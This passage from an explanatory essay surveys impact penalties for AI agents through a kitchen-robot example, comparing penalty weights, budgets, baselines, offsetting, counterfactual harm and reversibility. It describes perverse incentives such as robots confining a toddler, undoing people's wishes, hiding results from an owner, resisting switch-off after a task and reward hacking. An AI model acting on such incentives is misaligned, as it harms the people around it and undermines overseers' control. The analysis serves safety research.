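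Marklund and colleagues also define two values. *Baseline value* is how well things go if nobody deploys the robot. *Orthogonal value* is how well they go if the world follows a simple course unrelated to what people want, such as one in which every object's position is random. Orthogonal value is typically far lower. Breaking one vase leaves the outcome slightly below baseline value, which they call detrimental but hardly catastrophic, while reducing the house to a random arrangement takes it most of the way down to orthogonal value. The larger the gap between the two values, the more a general penalty has to protect.

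An engineer can use the premise to choose a value for λ. Suppose that in a tidy kitchen each unit of unplanned change has a 60% chance of making the owner 2 points worse off and a 40% chance of making them 0.5 points better off. The average loss is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 point, so the engineer would set λ to 1. In a messy kitchen the chances might be 20% and 80%. The average loss is then 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the penalty is unjustified. In an even messier kitchen, where the average change benefits the owner, λ should be negative, which the formula doesn't allow.

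An impact penalty can also prevent helpful side effects. Suppose that, instead of the vase, there is a heap of broken glass where the toddler plays, and the robot would sweep it safely aside if it took the short route. The measure still counts 5 units for that route, so at λ = 1 the robot goes round the heap and leaves it there. With the plain task reward, the robot would have cleared the glass by luck. Lindner and colleagues describe an industrial system that finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, which an impact penalty would discourage it from using. Leike and colleagues likewise noted that comparison with inaction is a problem when inaction leads to an undesirable outcome.

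For the milk robot this is a fairly mild failure. The plain task reward also gives it no reason to clear the glass if doing so takes even one extra step. The penalty removes only the help that the robot would have given without extra steps, and the kitchen ends up about as dangerous as it would have been without a robot. An owner who bought the robot to make the house safer would be disappointed, but should have included safety in the task.

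### The weight as a measure of doubt

Turner and colleagues suggest that, "loosely speaking", λ expresses how far the designer believes the task reward may be wrong. An engineer who is sure the milk reward includes everything that matters would set λ to 0 and let the robot take the short route, but one who suspects it leaves out a lot would choose a larger λ and accept more detours.

This reading is attractive, but doubt justifies a penalty only if the engineer expects changes to do more harm than good on average. If the missing terms were as likely to favour a change as to oppose it, they would average out to zero, and an engineer interested only in the average would set λ to 0 however unsure he was. Amodei and colleagues assume that changes tend to be harmful in a related proposal, where the robot is unsure of its reward and starts from the belief that a random change is more likely to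 be bad than good. This gives the robot its own reason to avoid large effects. λ must also be rescaled with the task reward, which is another reason to take the reading loosely, since an engineer who doubles every reward hasn't become any less certain.

An engineer who doubts the stated reward can also derive a penalty by planning for the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the stated reward has a known correlation *r* with the true one when a trusted *reference policy* chooses the actions. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward consistent with that correlation. This policy maximises the stated reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the weight on the penalty is √(1 − *r*²)/*r*. The weight is 0 when the correlation is perfect, about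 0.48 when it is 0.9, 1.73 when it is 0.5, and nearly 10 when it is 0.1.

This is the clearest version of λ as a measure of doubt, though it concerns a different penalty. The penalty grows as the robot's visits to states and choices of action differ from the reference policy's, whether or not anything in the kitchen changes. The robot would be penalised for taking a harmless new route but not for taking a familiar one that had always scratched the floor. The approach builds on *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024), which proved that a penalty of this type can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues applies only if everything the new policy does is something the reference policy sometimes does. The engineer also has to supply *r*, the correlation between the milk reward and the true reward, and it isn't obvious how anyone would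 measure it when nobody has written the true reward down.

### Budgets, constraints and thresholds

As an alternative to penalising impact, Amodei and colleagues mentioned giving the robot a limited "budget" of it. The robot takes the plan with the highest task reward among those within the budget. In the original kitchen, a budget of 3 units rules out the short route and permits the careful one. With the 99 trivial units added, a budget of 102 does the same, although no value of λ could.

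Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain why a limit can succeed where a fixed weight fails. On a plot of task reward against impact, a weighted sum can never select a plan that lies below the straight line from staying put to the short route. In the kitchen with trivial disturbance, the careful route has a reward of 8.6 at an impact of 100, just below the line's 8.65. In the original kitchen, the line is at only 1.8 when the impact is 1, and the careful route is far above it.

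A budget is a *hard constraint*, a limit the robot must keep to however much task reward it could gain by exceeding it. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can be seen as the *Lagrange multiplier* of such a constraint, the weight at which the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. Instead of guessing this weight, an algorithm can adjust it during training, raising λ when the robot exceeds its budget and lowering it when the robot stays under it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this for a different problem, training agents to withstand interference. Researchers working on that problem usually find the weight by trying many values. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven full training runs,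 while a constrained method needed one.

In the kitchen, this method can meet the budget on average while the robot breaks the vase on every other errand. Suppose λ starts at 0, the budget is 3, and after each errand λ rises by 0.02 for every unit of impact above the budget or falls by 0.02 for every unit below it. The robot breaks the vase on each of the first three errands, which raises λ to 0.12. It then takes the careful route once, λ falls to 0.08, and it breaks another vase on the next errand. From then on it alternates between the two routes, with an average impact of exactly 3. To prevent this, the budget has to apply to each errand separately.

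One advantage of limits is that anyone can check them. Ramirez and colleagues observe that lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, whereas relaxing a stated limit plainly changes the requirement. They accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better. Impact seems to fall somewhere between a requirement and a soft preference. Engineers know what a limit on a computer's memory means, but few owners could say whether 102 units of impact is too many. In the noisier kitchen, the robot breaks the vase with a budget of 105 and brings no milk with a budget of 99.

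Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the task reward and the impact as separate scores, and can combine them in ways other than addition. The engineer could penalise the square of the impact. In the noisier kitchen, the squared impact is 10,816 for the route that breaks the vase and 10,000 for the careful route, and the careful route again scores highest for a range of λ, between about 0.00049 and 0.00086. But the penalty for breaking the vase now depends on the trivial changes in the kitchen. Breaking it adds 24 to the squared impact in the quiet kitchen and 816 in the noisier one.

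Another rule ranks the scores by priority. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the robot optimise its task first, then sacrifice up to a set amount of task reward, the *slack*, to reduce side effects as far as possible. With a slack of 0.5, any plan worth at least 8.5 is acceptable, and the robot takes the careful route because it has the lowest impact of the acceptable plans. The 99 trivial units don't affect this choice because they don't change which route has less impact.

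| Rule | Settings that save the vase and bring the milk | The same with 99 trivial units |
|---|---|---|
| λ × impact | λ from 0.1 to 8.6 | none |
| λ × impact squared | λ from 0.017 to 8.6 | λ from 0.00049 to 0.00086 |
| Budget for each errand | 1 to just under 5 | 100 to just under 104 |
| Task first, with slack | 0.4 to just under 9 | 0.4 to just under 9 |

*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) reports testing slack on a real robot in a household. The robot had a monitoring job and a region to avoid. With no slack, it prioritised monitoring and incurred the penalty for the region. With some slack, its path bent away from the region on the way to the goal. The researchers had told the robot which region to avoid, so the trial supports the method of combining objectives but not any general measure of impact.

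An engineer can also reverse the priorities and put low impact first. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested several rules based on priorities and found that noisy estimates during learning caused problems for these rules. For example, if the impact threshold is 3 and the estimated impact of the careful route wavers between 2.9 and 3.1, fetching the milk will keep switching between allowed and forbidden.

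Slack does best in the table, but it has a serious weakness that doesn't show up in the three kitchen plans. A robot that puts the task first and has a slack of 0.5 will never give up on the milk. If every route to the fridge did at least 1,000 units of damage, it would still take the least damaging one. A robot with an ordinary penalty at λ = 1 would stay where it was.

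## Choosing what to compare with: the baseline

So far we have assumed that nothing in the kitchen changes unless the robot changes it. In that case, the state before the errand is the same as the state the kitchen would be in now if the robot had stood still, so an engineer can use either as the baseline for the penalty. With a toddler in the room moving things around, the two states differ, and a poor choice of baseline can give the robot an incentive to control the toddler or to undo its own work.

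### Three baselines in one kitchen

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- The *starting-state* baseline is the kitchen as it was when the robot began the errand.
- The *inaction* baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had taken the null action at every step.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had acted exactly as it did until the last step and then taken the null action once.

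The *null action* stands for doing nothing. In their paper it has the same effect as switching the robot off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein used a slightly different comparison, a world in which nobody ever switches the AI on. Lindner and colleagues note that these two baselines can differ because even an idle robot may affect its surroundings, for instance if a toddler walks into it.

Suppose the toddler holds a cup of juice and will tip it onto the floor during the errand unless the robot intervenes. The measure counts the puddle as 5 units and, as before, a locked-up child as 3 and milk outside the fridge as 1. Locking the door still adds 5 steps. The robot can also carry the milk back to the fridge after delivering it, which adds 7 steps. With the first two baselines, the robot pays once, for the difference at the end of the errand. With stepwise inaction, it pays for the difference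 that each step makes. At λ = 1 the totals are:

| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful route | 2.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Careful route, then milk back in the fridge | 2.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Door locked, then careful route | 4.1 | −0.9 | 4.1 |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot is penalised for the puddle even though the toddler made it, so it scores highest by locking the child up. The all-values reward had the same flaw. The robot would lock the door even with no milk to fetch, because locking it scores −3.5 and standing still scores −5. Researchers call this *interference*, or sometimes *clinginess*.

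The penalty also applies to changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a restaurant conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so a robot with the starting-state baseline has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Similarly, the milk-fetching robot has a reason to bring the owner the milk and then stop the owner from drinking it.

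*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise test for this fault. If some policy scores higher than the default (here, standing still) when policies are scored on the penalty alone, without the task reward, then the penalty creates an incentive to interfere.

The inaction baseline passes this test in any kitchen without random events, because a robot that stands still matches the baseline and receives no penalty. The puddle appears in both the actual state and the baseline, so it adds nothing to the penalty. If the robot locks the child up, the penalty covers both the dry floor and the locked door, because neither is in the baseline.

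But with this baseline the robot scores highest by delivering the milk, collecting its 10 points and then putting the milk back. Undoing an effect to lower the measured impact is called *offsetting*. The robot does it whenever λ is above 0.7, so the range of λ that leaves the owner with milk and a vase shrinks from 0.1–8.6 to 0.1–0.7. A larger λ doesn't help, because delivering and returning the milk scores 7.9 however large λ is. If the penalty applies at every moment, as in the general formula, even a λ of 0.05 takes away 5 points when the milk stays out for a hundred moments, while carrying it back loses the robot only about 1. The starting-state baseline has the same fault, since the milk began in the fridge. With the inaction baseline, though, the robot has no reason to put the milk back if the owner would otherwise have fetched it, because the baseline then has milk on the table too.

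Stepwise inaction removes the robot's motive to put the milk back. The robot gets a penalty of 1 unit for taking the milk out of the fridge and none for leaving it on the table, because the milk would also be there if the robot had paused. Putting it back would add another unit. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because it doesn't penalise the effects of one action several times and never penalises inaction.

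### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction can miss effects that take time to appear. Suppose the robot leaves the fridge door open and the food spoils 200 steps later. By then, doing nothing for one step would not prevent the spoilage, so the robot is penalised only for moving the door. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, the baseline already includes the broken vase.

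The usual fix is to compare *rollouts*, or simulated futures. After each action, the robot simulates the future twice, once from the actual state and once from the state it would be in if it had paused. In both simulations, it does nothing from then on. The robot is penalised for the difference between the two futures when it opens the door, long before any food spoils.

The result depends on which future moments the robot compares. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at one later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues counts every later moment, giving a difference *k* moments ahead the weight (1 − γ)γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1. A difference that begins after 200 moments and then lasts has a total weight of γ^200, which is 0.13 when γ is 0.99 and 0.82 when γ is 0.999. If spoiled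 food counts as a difference of 6 units, the robot is penalised for 0.8 units in the first case and 4.9 in the second. An engineer who wants the penalty to cover slow damage needs a γ very close to 1 and a simulator that stays accurate over that many moments.

With stepwise inaction, the robot gets no credit for closing the fridge, even if its rollouts are perfect. Suppose γ is so close to 1 that the robot is penalised for the full 6 units, and that closing the door takes one step. The robot is penalised for the spoiled food as soon as it opens the door, because in the simulation it does nothing afterwards. It then scores 1.6 if it leaves the door open and 1.5 if it closes it. If the measure counts improvements as well as losses, closing the door scores −4.5, because the robot is also penalised for saving food that would otherwise have spoiled. With the inaction baseline, leaving the door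 open scores 1.6 and closing it scores 7.5.

### Good and bad offsetting

Owners want the robot to close the fridge after taking out the milk, but they don't want it to put the milk back. Both actions undo something the robot did. The inaction baseline encourages both, while the stepwise inaction baseline encourages neither.

Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show the same split. In the first, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline, the robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. In the second, a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors if the door stays open. The robot should undo its action by shutting the door. With stepwise inaction, it receives the penalty for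 the broken vase when it opens the door, so it has no reason to shut it.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to the purpose of the task. Saving the vase on the belt is the purpose of its task, whereas opening the front door is only a means of reaching the shop. They suggest using the inaction baseline and giving the robot points in every state where the task is complete, so that the task reward discourages it from undoing the result. The milk robot would then earn points for each moment the milk is on the table and would stop earning them if it put the milk back.

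Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the robot ignore side effects of the completed task. Many tasks have no state that counts as complete. Finally, a robot that keeps earning points after the job is done has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The milk-fetching robot would also have a reason to stop its owner from drinking the milk, which is the interference that the inaction baseline was meant to remove.

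Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, collected test cases for impact penalties from papers, essays and conversations. Four of them separate the baselines. The table gives the behaviour that each baseline encourages:

| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot folds laundry while its owner eats sushi nearby | takes the sushi away | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
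| A robot has to take a vase off a conveyor belt | keeps it off | puts it back | keeps it off |
| A robot has to paint a car pink, and the owner will then tell everyone | hides the new colour from the owner | hides the new colour from the owner | lets the owner see it |
| A robot has nearly finished a nuclear power plant but not its safety features | adds them | adds them | has no reason to add them |

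Lindner and colleagues propose using a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it causes, to tell good offsetting from bad. The engineer marks the goal state, such as milk on the table. The robot may not tamper with the children of that state in the graph, which are consequences of the task, but it may undo anything else. The unbroken vase on the belt follows from the goal, so the robot leaves it intact. The open fridge door leads to the goal but doesn't follow from it, so the robot may close it. The rule also stops the robot from interfering with the owner's reaction to the pink car.

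They acknowledge that the proposal covers only tasks with a distinct goal state. It also seems to protect harmful consequences of the goal. If the toddler pulls the carton off the table, the puddle is a consequence of the milk having been there, so the proposal forbids the robot from mopping it up. Radiation is a consequence of a working power plant in the same way. An engineer would have to mark which events are consequences and which of those consequences people want.

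Filan disagreed with Alexander Turner, whose penalty uses stepwise inaction, about whether a robot should undo its effects at all. Turner had included "no offsetting" in a list of desirable properties for an impact measure, but later stopped endorsing the list as a way to grade measures. The worry also covered offsetting planned in advance, such as building a device that takes the vase off the belt and puts it back when a single button is pressed. Turner asked how a robot could decide which effects to undo without judging which ones are bad, since an impact penalty is supposed to work without such judgments. Filan had no answer and said he had become more pessimistic about finding any sensible impact measure.

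His own concern was what happens after something goes wrong. Suppose the robot drops the milk and it spills on the floor. With the inaction baseline, the robot has a reason to mop it up, because the floor would be dry if the robot had never acted. With stepwise inaction, the spill becomes part of the baseline, so the robot leaves it there. Turner replied that a robot that has just made a mistake probably still has a wrong model of the world, so its repair may go wrong too, and that it should do nothing and let people clean up. Filan agreed for cases where people are already moving to shut the robot down, but pointed out that people may take a while to notice the problem. He also thought that many such mishaps come from unlikely events, or from foreseen ones such as an earthquake, and that these don't show that the robot's model is wrong.

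Turner's argument is convincing for a robot that mistook the toddler for furniture, since nobody would want it to attempt a repair based on that misunderstanding. The argument is much weaker for a robot that drops the milk because its gripper is wet. That robot can know that grips fail once in a thousand times and that a mop removes milk, and its owner would be annoyed if it didn't clean up the spill.

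### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines work best when doing nothing is safe. Suppose the null action cuts power to the robot's motors. If the robot takes it halfway through lifting a full jug, the jug falls and breaks, which counts as 4 units of impact. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the robot is penalised for a broken jug as soon as it lifts the jug off the shelf, however carefully, because in the simulation it does nothing afterwards and drops it. From then on, the jug breaks in both simulated futures, so actually dropping it adds no further penalty.

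The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes the same problem for a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any point leads to a crash, so the robot driver gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues add that the ordinary inaction baseline can be just as bad if a person hands over control when the car is already moving.

For the jug, the engineer can define the null action as holding the arm still or lowering the load onto the nearest surface. A driving robot's null action could be to follow the road. But Krakovna and colleagues note that it is hard to define a safe default without referring to the task, and Lindner and colleagues say that writing one with expert knowledge takes time and isn't always feasible. Marklund and colleagues mention Kosoy's 2021 proposal to measure a system's performance against that of an agent that always hands the decision to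 a human. This would be a sensible standard for the jug if the owner is strong enough to hold it.

Another option, suggested by Lindner and colleagues, is to change the rollouts so that the simulated robot continues with its actual policy after the action under test, instead of freezing. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026), which isn't about impact penalties, defines an action's effects in a similar way, by assuming that a fixed policy continues afterwards. With this change to the rollouts, the simulated jug lands safely on the table. A robot that plans to close the fridge is also no longer penalised for spoiled food when it opens the door, so it has a reason to make that plan. However, it may have no reason to carry it out. Once the door is open, pausing and walking away both leave it open, so a robot that reconsiders at every step could avoid the penalty by planning to close the door,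 then leave it open to save a step.

### The same luck

Random events complicate any comparison with what would have happened. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues consider a robot that is standing still when a person walks in, and the person has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose the baseline is an average over these possibilities. A broken vase counts as 4 units, so the baseline contains 0.4 units of breakage. If the robot does nothing, it deviates by 3.6 units when the vase breaks and by 0.4 when it doesn't, or 0.72 on average. If it guards the vase, it always deviates by 0.4. At λ = 1, guarding the vase reduces the average penalty by 0.32 points, enough to justify three steps, so the robot again has a reason to interfere.

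Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the robot's effects with a baseline in which the same chance events happen. If the person was going to knock over the vase anyway, the vase is broken in the baseline, and otherwise it is whole. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but they don't see how to do it in a real room.

Lindner and colleagues develop another idea, taken from Armstrong and Levinstein, of comparing probabilities. The engineer works out how likely each state of the kitchen is if the robot acts and if it does nothing, and penalises the difference between the two distributions. A robot that stands still receives no penalty, because the distributions are identical. This method could also remove much of the penalty for trivial disturbances, which left no workable λ in the noisier kitchen. If draughts and passing feet already make the position of every speck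 of dust unpredictable, the robot's movements barely change the probabilities. One weakness is that if visitors would break the vase one time in ten, a robot could protect it from them and then break it itself just as often without changing the odds. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty built on the idea.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, also compare what happened with what would have happened, but they measure the difference by how well off a person is. They compare the person's actual utility with the utility the person would have had if the agent had taken a chosen *default action*. Harm is the amount by which the person is worse off, and it is zero if the person is no worse off:

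harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The calculation assumes the same chance events in both cases, as far as they can be inferred from the actual outcome. The agent then maximises the person's utility minus λ times the harm.

Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of all untreated patients and two treatments for it. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, so an agent that looks only at outcomes can't choose between them. But doctors prefer the first treatment, which never kills anyone who would have lived, while the second does so in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases.

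The same applies to the toddler, who has a 30% chance of a mishap worth −20 when the robot keeps clear. Suppose that on another route the robot blocks the way to every existing danger but has a 30% chance of tripping the child itself. The expected loss is 6 points either way, so an all-values reward scores the two routes equally. In 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, the robot on the second route hurts a child who would have been fine, which is 4.2 points of harm. In another 21%, it spares the child a mishap, which is 4.2 points of benefit. Richens and colleagues proved that the change in expected utility always equals the benefit minus the harm. Adding a penalty on harm therefore makes keeping clear score higher.

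In their second example, an AI assistant manages an investment for a client called Alice. If the assistant penalises variation in her return, it will shrink or even cancel the investment, and will never make a trade that is guaranteed to add $10. It treats market losses as if it had caused them, much as a robot with the starting-state baseline treats the toddler's puddle. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

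Accepting slightly worse performance sometimes greatly reduces harm. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extended the approach to decisions over many steps. Using data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, Li and colleagues penalised the estimated chance that a treatment left a patient worse off than a reference treatment. In one setting, this cut the harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081 and the average outcome from 6.06 to 5.11. No patient receives both treatments, so the data can't show how a patient's outcomes under the two are correlated. Li and colleagues had to assume a value for this correlation and check how other values changed the results.

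A harm penalty needs a utility function, so it brings back the problem of writing down what people value. But it makes some errors in that function less dangerous, such as a confinement weight *w* that is too low. Locking the door harms the child in the 70% of cases where nothing would have gone wrong, so the expected harm is 0.7*w*. Without the penalty, the robot leaves the door open when *w* is above 5.5. The penalty lowers that threshold to 5.5 / 1.7, or about 3.2, at λ = 1, and to about 0.7 at λ = 10. If the engineer forgot about confinement and *w* is 0, the harm is also 0, and the robot locks the door at any λ.

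### Harms the robot merely allows

With an inaction baseline, the robot gets no penalty for a mishap that would have happened without it. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues defend this by saying that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which may well be bad, and to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. This filter keeps the robot from running the household. But, like the plain task reward, it also gives the robot no reason to turn a pan handle out of the toddler's reach.

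Some versions of the penalty discourage the robot from preventing damage. Suppose a tea towel catches fire and the kitchen will burn unless the robot smothers the flames. In the baseline, where the robot does nothing, the kitchen is destroyed and ends up, say, 20 units from its present state. If the measure counts differences in either direction, putting out the fire is a deviation of 20 units, and the robot loses 20 points at λ = 1. It would lose nearly as much by shouting to the owner, if the owner would then put out the fire. The robot is indifferent to putting out the fire only if the measure counts losses alone, as counterfactual harm does.

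Filan and Turner disagreed about this as well. Turner thought that saving people from natural disasters was a high-impact act and not the job of a low-impact agent. Filan replied that preventing a disaster and causing one seem to belong in different categories. Aiming to keep the world roughly as it used to be would favour prevention, without requiring detailed knowledge of human values. But that aim is close to the starting-state baseline, so a robot that puts out the fire because of it will also take away the sushi.

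Choosing a default other than doing nothing can avoid this problem. Richens and colleagues discuss Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If giving nothing is the default, she has merely failed to benefit him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, and she harms him by keeping them. An owner who expects the robot to watch the child could make "turn in pan handles and report fires" part of the default. The robot would then be penalised for failing to do so, and would still have no reason to lock any doors. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and leave the choice to whoever applies the definition.

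Even if the penalty ignores harms that the robot merely allows, it should include harms that the robot gets someone else to do. If a penalty ignored everything people did, the robot could avoid it by asking the toddler to push the vase out of its way. With the inaction baseline, the penalty includes this breakage, because the toddler would have left the vase alone if the robot had said nothing.

The baseline misses harm the robot causes if the same harm would have happened anyway. If the toddler was about to break the vase, the robot can break it first without penalty, because the vase would have ended up broken either way. Philosophers call this *preemption*. Richens and colleagues use the case of Alice, who steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have done so. They measure only the direct effect of Alice's act, holding Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Eve didn't rob Bob, so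 without Alice's act he would still have his clubs. Likewise, the toddler didn't break the vase, so the robot receives the full penalty of 4 units.

Measuring only direct effects gives the wrong answer when the robot bruises the toddler's arm while pulling the child away from a pan of hot oil. This measure counts the bruise but not the burn the robot was trying to prevent, and most parents would say the robot did no harm. Richens and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that two situations can have the same causal structure but need opposite verdicts. They conclude that no single formula covers both, so the engineer has to specify which causal paths count as well as which default to use.

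## Measuring change by features and by what can still be reached

The kitchen examples so far use assumed impact values of 4 units for a broken vase and 1 for milk outside the fridge. A real deviation measure has to calculate such values from the two states it compares. One kind of measure describes each state as a list of features, such as where the milk is and whether the vase is whole, and adds up the differences. Another kind compares which states the robot could still reach from each one.

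### Distance between lists of features

Suppose the engineer measures change as mass times distance moved, in kilogram-metres. The milk weighs 1 kilogram and travels 5 metres, so fetching it counts as 5 units. The vase also weighs 1 kilogram, but its pieces scatter only half a metre, so breaking it adds 0.5 units. If the measure also includes air, and each step displaces 1 unit of it, the careful route adds 14 units and the short route adds 10.

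| What the measure counts | Short route | Careful route | λ that saves the vase and brings the milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the vase, place of the milk | 5 | 1 | 0.1 to 8.6 |
| Displacement of solid objects | 5.5 | 5 | 0.8 to 1.72 |
| Displacement of solid objects and air | 15.5 | 19 | none |

With air included, the short route scores higher at every λ. A larger λ increases the difference, so the penalty gives the robot an extra reason to break the vase.

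Arbital's entry on low impact describes a general distance measure that counts every moved atom, which would include those in the air. Amodei and colleagues warned that a penalty on distance may depend heavily on how the engineer represents the state. In their example, a spinning fan could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation. If the features include the angle of the blades, the fan changes at every moment, and a robot with the starting-state baseline has a reason to stop it. If the features record only whether the fan is on, the robot is penalised for stopping it.

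### Billions of coarse features

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to make the choice of any single feature matter less by using millions or even billions of variables. They sort possible worlds into cells according to the values of these variables, and treat worlds in the same cell as equivalent. Their suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables should be so varied that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI only estimates how likely their values are. The list must leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is running, such as its own electricity use, but it could include the electricity use of the whole county.

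The impact is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

impact = max over cells of |P(cell, if the AI is on) − P(cell, if the AI is off)|

Using probabilities instead of single histories avoids penalising the AI for consequences that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob, partly because breakfast was apricots and not biscuits, and Alice wins. The choice of breakfast had a large effect, but it hardly changed either candidate's chances as estimated beforehand, so its measured impact is low.

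The maximum in this formula can make a large impact look small when there are many variables. Suppose the vase has a 98% chance of being whole at midnight if the robot stays off, and no chance if the robot takes the short route. With the vase as the only variable, the impact is 0.98. If we add ten unrelated variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, they divide each cell into 1,024 smaller ones, and the impact of breaking the vase drops to about 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for "softer" versions of the maximum. Adding the differences over all cells and halving the total, for instance, gives 0.98 in both cases.

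Lindner and colleagues see two problems that coarse features don't solve. A small disturbance can grow until it changes a coarse variable such as the weather. An advanced system may also need to change its own features to predict well, and then the engineer no longer controls how coarse they are. Comparing probabilities helps with the first problem only while the system can't predict how the disturbance will grow. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that an AI's limited foresight makes their method easier to apply, because it keeps the two probabilities close together.

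A comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a forum post about the same approach, makes the harsher objection that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. A milk robot couldn't do this, but the incentive is real. Any system that can foresee a deviation and easily correct it gains by doing so, and with billions of variables on the list, there are many deviations to correct.

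### A list of permitted changes

*Whitelisting* replaces the list of forbidden changes with a list of permitted ones, and penalises the robot for every change that isn't on it. For the milk errand, the list might let the fridge door open and shut and let the milk move from the fridge to the table. The robot would be penalised if a vase broke into pieces, or for any other damage the engineer never thought of, because those changes aren't on the list.

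Because cameras make mistakes, the penalty can apply to the robot's beliefs about each object. If the robot is 95% sure that the object on the floor is a vase, and later 95% sure that it is broken pottery, then 90 percentage points of belief have moved from "vase" to "broken pottery". The list doesn't permit that change, so the impact is 0.9. The engineer could still permit the reverse change, so that the robot can mend a vase without penalty.

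Gaps in a whitelist do less harm than gaps in a list of forbidden changes. A robot whose whitelist omits opening the fridge may bring no milk, but the owner will notice and can add the missing entry. But the method depends on how the robot categorises objects. If the robot erases the messages on an answering machine, it still classes the machine as an answering machine, so the penalty is zero. Whitelisting also needs a suitable baseline, or the robot will have a reason to stop the toddler from making changes that aren't on the list.

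Krakovna and colleagues describe a related method by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh, in which the robot may change some features freely and asks a supervisor about the others. Krakovna's group considers the method promising but points out that somebody has to supply the features, which adds to the designer's work.

### Irreversible changes

A measure based on irreversibility depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline. The *reachability* of one state from another is γ^*N*, where *N* is the fewest steps needed to get there and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 for each step. (If outcomes are random, it is the average of γ^*N* under the best policy.) If the robot can't get there, the reachability is 0. *Unreachability*, the simplest measure of this kind, is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the actual state. When γ is 1, unreachability is 0 for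 anything the robot can undo and 1 for anything it can't.

This works well for the original errand. The robot can put the milk back, so the careful route has no impact, while the short route has an impact of 1. Any λ above 0.4 saves the vase, and the robot still fetches the milk however large λ is.

Suppose the owner also wants the carton opened. The robot can't restore a broken seal, so both routes have an impact of 1, and the short route still scores 0.4 higher at every λ. Once the task requires one irreversible step, the robot can break every vase without any further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this insensitivity to magnitude. Replacing the penalty with a strict rule doesn't help, because a robot that must always be able to return to its starting state can never make an omelette, however large the reward.

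Developers of software agents also use reversibility to decide which actions need a person's approval. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4. An R1 action can be undone exactly, while an R2 action may leave a limited difference that the user accepts. Sending content to outsiders belongs in R4, because deleting the message doesn't make its readers forget it. The worst effect of an action determines its class, so an action already in R4 stays there however much more damage it does. Their draft registry places 115 of 536 tools in R4. *POLAR* (2026) also scores how far an agent can undo its tool calls, and it gives every irreversible call 0. Missing these differences in severity matters less for an approval rule than for a penalty, because the person who has to approve an action can still consider how bad it is. Waghmare and Sufi say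 that their classes don't replace an assessment of severity.

Their experiments also show that returning to the starting state can do damage. After an agent edited a file and another writer changed it, the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This returned the file to its starting state but erased the other writer's work. A merging procedure kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

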